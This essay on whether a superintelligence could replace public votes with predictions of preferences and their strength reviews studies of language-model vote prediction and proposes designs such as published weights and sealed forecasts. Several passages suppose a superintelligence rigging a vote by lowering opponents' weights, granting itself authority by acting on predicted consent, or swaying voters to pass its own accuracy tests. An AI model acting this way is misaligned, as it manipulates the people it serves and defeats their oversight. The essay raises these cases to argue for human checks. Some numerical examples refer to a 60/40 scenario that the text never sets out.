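Present AI systems are fairly good at predicting which side people are on. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, used two language models to predict how 10,912 Americans voted in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 from their race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. The predictions were right about 85% of the time, but for some groups the predicted vote share was wrong by 10 points or more. Asking repeatedly didn't help, because the models kept making the same mistakes, and telling them to be fair could double a group's error. Hiding people's education from one of the models cut its largest error between education groups by 64% without reducing its accuracy, but hiding their race made errors between racial groups worse.

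Even a few errors can change the result if they are concentrated in one group. An estimator that was right about 89 people out of 100 would still reverse the result if it mistook 11 of the forty for supporters. Eleven mistaken voters in that group would have the same effect.

Records of a person's own choices can improve predictions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used an experiment in which Brazilians chose between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main presidential candidates in 2022. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the others more accurately than a rule that everyone always sides with the candidate who shares their political orientation. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes that AI systems vote on shareholders' behalf, cites evidence that personal detail makes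 predictions more accurate and less biased.

Answers to new questions are harder to predict. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a model that predicted missing answers well in a long-running American survey, but was less accurate on questions the survey had never asked. A question about the permanent change would probably be new in this way. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), predictions matched people's answers 61% of the time on average across 133 questions from another American survey. For 40 of those questions, the predictions contained no useful information about individuals. For the 2024 presidential vote and for questions about Gaza, the model predicted nearly the same answer for everyone.

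The evidence on estimating strength of opinion is less encouraging. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that language models did best on opinions closely tied to party and worst on personal judgements, and that their answers varied too little. On a question about strong leaders, the variance ratio was between 0.32 and 0.46, where 1 would mean that predictions varied as much as real answers. A model can keep its average error low by guessing close to the average answer for everyone, as *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found with personality questionnaires.

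For example, suppose an estimator moved everyone's weight two-thirds of the way towards the average of 1.8. Each of the sixty would have a weight of about 1.53 and each of the forty a weight of 2.2, so the change would pass by 92 to 88.

Models can also exaggerate the differences between groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. An estimator with this fault would often misjudge people who disagree with their own group.

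A superintelligence with detailed personal records would surely predict votes much better than these models, so we can't infer its error rates from theirs. The harder problem is checking its accuracy. Predictions can be accurate on average but badly wrong about individuals and minorities, and researchers found these errors only by comparing the predictions with real answers.

### What a vote does besides supplying information

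Now suppose the estimates are perfect, so that only the fourth step is in doubt. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) lists three common justifications for democracy: it makes the use of power legitimate, it shares power in a way that reflects people's moral equality and prevents domination, and it leads to better-informed decisions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) adds that people are more likely to accept a system they have helped to shape. Perfect estimates would undermine only the claim about better-informed decisions.

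Legitimacy depends partly on permission. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask, because a correct prediction doesn't give the surgeon permission to operate. Bachmann and colleagues treat whether to use an AI system in a given setting as the first collective decision about it. If a superintelligence predicted that people would agree to its use and acted on that prediction, it would be granting itself authority. This is a strong reason to vote on whether to let a superintelligence estimate results, but a weaker reason to vote on every later question, since people can consent to many decisions at once, as a patient can consent to a whole course of treatment.

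A defender of estimation could reply that people keep their power without a ballot, because the result changes whenever their preferences do. If enough of the forty stopped minding about the change, the superintelligence would notice and go ahead. But people have this power only while the superintelligence chooses to respond to them. A binding vote lets them refuse something it expected them to accept, though something other than the ballot must make the superintelligence obey the count.

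A vote can also test the estimates. The superintelligence could submit a sealed forecast before a random sample of 1,000 people votes in secret. If the forecast were right, the sample's result would usually be within about 3 percentage points of it. Sampling a few hundred people from one group would reveal most 10-point errors about that group. The superintelligence might still pass the test by persuading people to vote as it had predicted, so it would have to stay out of the campaign.

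Intensity can't be tested in a similar way, because no ballot reveals a person's true weight. A superintelligence that wanted the permanent change could predict every vote correctly and still get its way by giving each of the forty opponents a weight below 1.5. People therefore have more reason to distrust the weights it assigns than its predictions of how they would vote.

An upcoming vote gives people a reason to learn about a question and argue over it, and some will change their minds. The superintelligence could simulate that debate and act on the opinions people would have reached. But then the sixty would not learn what the change would do to the forty, who would not hear the sixty's reasons for it. That is a real loss for an important decision that everyone must live with, but hardly one for minor decisions. Answering a thousand questions a day at a minute each would take nearly 17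 hours, so people would have to leave most decisions to estimates or representatives anyway.

Repeated votes let people undo mistakes. Forethought suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, and quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, a satellite communications project, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Repeated votes can't undo an irreversible change. A partial substitute is to hold two votes a year apart beforehand and make the change only if it wins both. That would also weaken a persuasive AI campaign just before the first vote, since much of its effect would probably have worn off by the second.

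### Three ways to divide the work

A superintelligence could leave different parts of the decision to people.

| Design | Who decides which side a person is on | Who sets the weights | When people can correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights with human ballots | The person | The superintelligence, before the vote | Before and during the vote |
| Estimates that people can contest | The superintelligence, unless the person objects | The superintelligence | Before the decision takes effect |
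| Full estimation | The superintelligence | The superintelligence | Usually afterwards |

A system that combines human ballots with estimated weights has to settle how far to trust the estimates. Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2025), in *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions*, study votes in which people rank the options and an unreliable source predicts how strong their preferences are. Their proofs use a case like this. Ninety people form nine groups of ten. Each group has its own favourite, and all nine rank the same compromise second. Everyone is predicted to value their first and second choices at 0.5 each, which would make the compromise worth 45 in total and each group's favourite only 5. But if people actually value only their first choice, at 1 each, the compromise is worth nothing and each favourite is worth 10.

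A rule that always trusts the prediction can therefore lose everything, but ignoring the prediction gives up the benefit when it is right. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that with m options, a rule can have a distortion of about λm when the predictions are right and m³/λ when they are wrong, where λ, a number between 1 and m, sets how cautious the rule is. With ten options, and ignoring constant factors, the most cautious version has a distortion of 100 in either case. The least cautious has 10 if the predictions are right and 1,000 if they are wrong. Tossing a coin between the predicted best option and the choice of the best rankings-only rule would, on average, secure at least half of what either achieves, but few people would want to settle a permanent change that way.

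With only two options, a limit on the weights is a simpler safeguard. If nobody's weight can be more than three times anyone else's, a group with less than a quarter of the voters can't win, however large the superintelligence thinks its losses are. The forty could still win. But the limit might not save a very small group from ruin, so such a group would need rights that no vote could override. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that once the weights are fixed, people have no reason to vote dishonestly.

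Under the second design, the superintelligence announces its calculated result and acts on it unless people object. This protects people who don't vote, because the estimates would count all forty opponents even if many of them would not have voted. Ovadya and colleagues describe a level of democracy at which the public's decision takes effect unless an authority vetoes it. Here the roles are reversed, so the public has to notice a mistake and organise against it.

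Asking everyone to ratify the result would defeat the purpose. In an equal vote, the sixty would reject any estimate that blocked the change. In a weighted vote, the outcome would depend on the same superintelligence-assigned weights that people were being asked to accept. People would do better to approve the method before they know which questions will come up, as with the choice of a common scale. A successful challenge could then trigger a ballot with the weights already fixed. Anyone should be able to correct the superintelligence about which side they are on just by telling it. But it should ask for evidence from people who say they care more than it estimated, because otherwise everyone would say so.

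Replacing a vote entirely with an estimate is near the bottom of Ovadya and colleagues' scale, where the public at most informs an authority that decides alone. It suits decisions that are small, frequent and easy to reverse, such as the timing of traffic lights. Random samples could check the predictions, and a regular vote could decide whether to continue the arrangement.

People should vote on the permanent change themselves, because voting takes little effort compared with what they could lose, and nobody could reverse a change based on a wrong estimate. The superintelligence should still record a forecast before the vote. If the ballots differed sharply from the forecast, people would have good reason to delay the change whatever the result, because a system that misjudged which side they were on may also have misjudged how much they cared.
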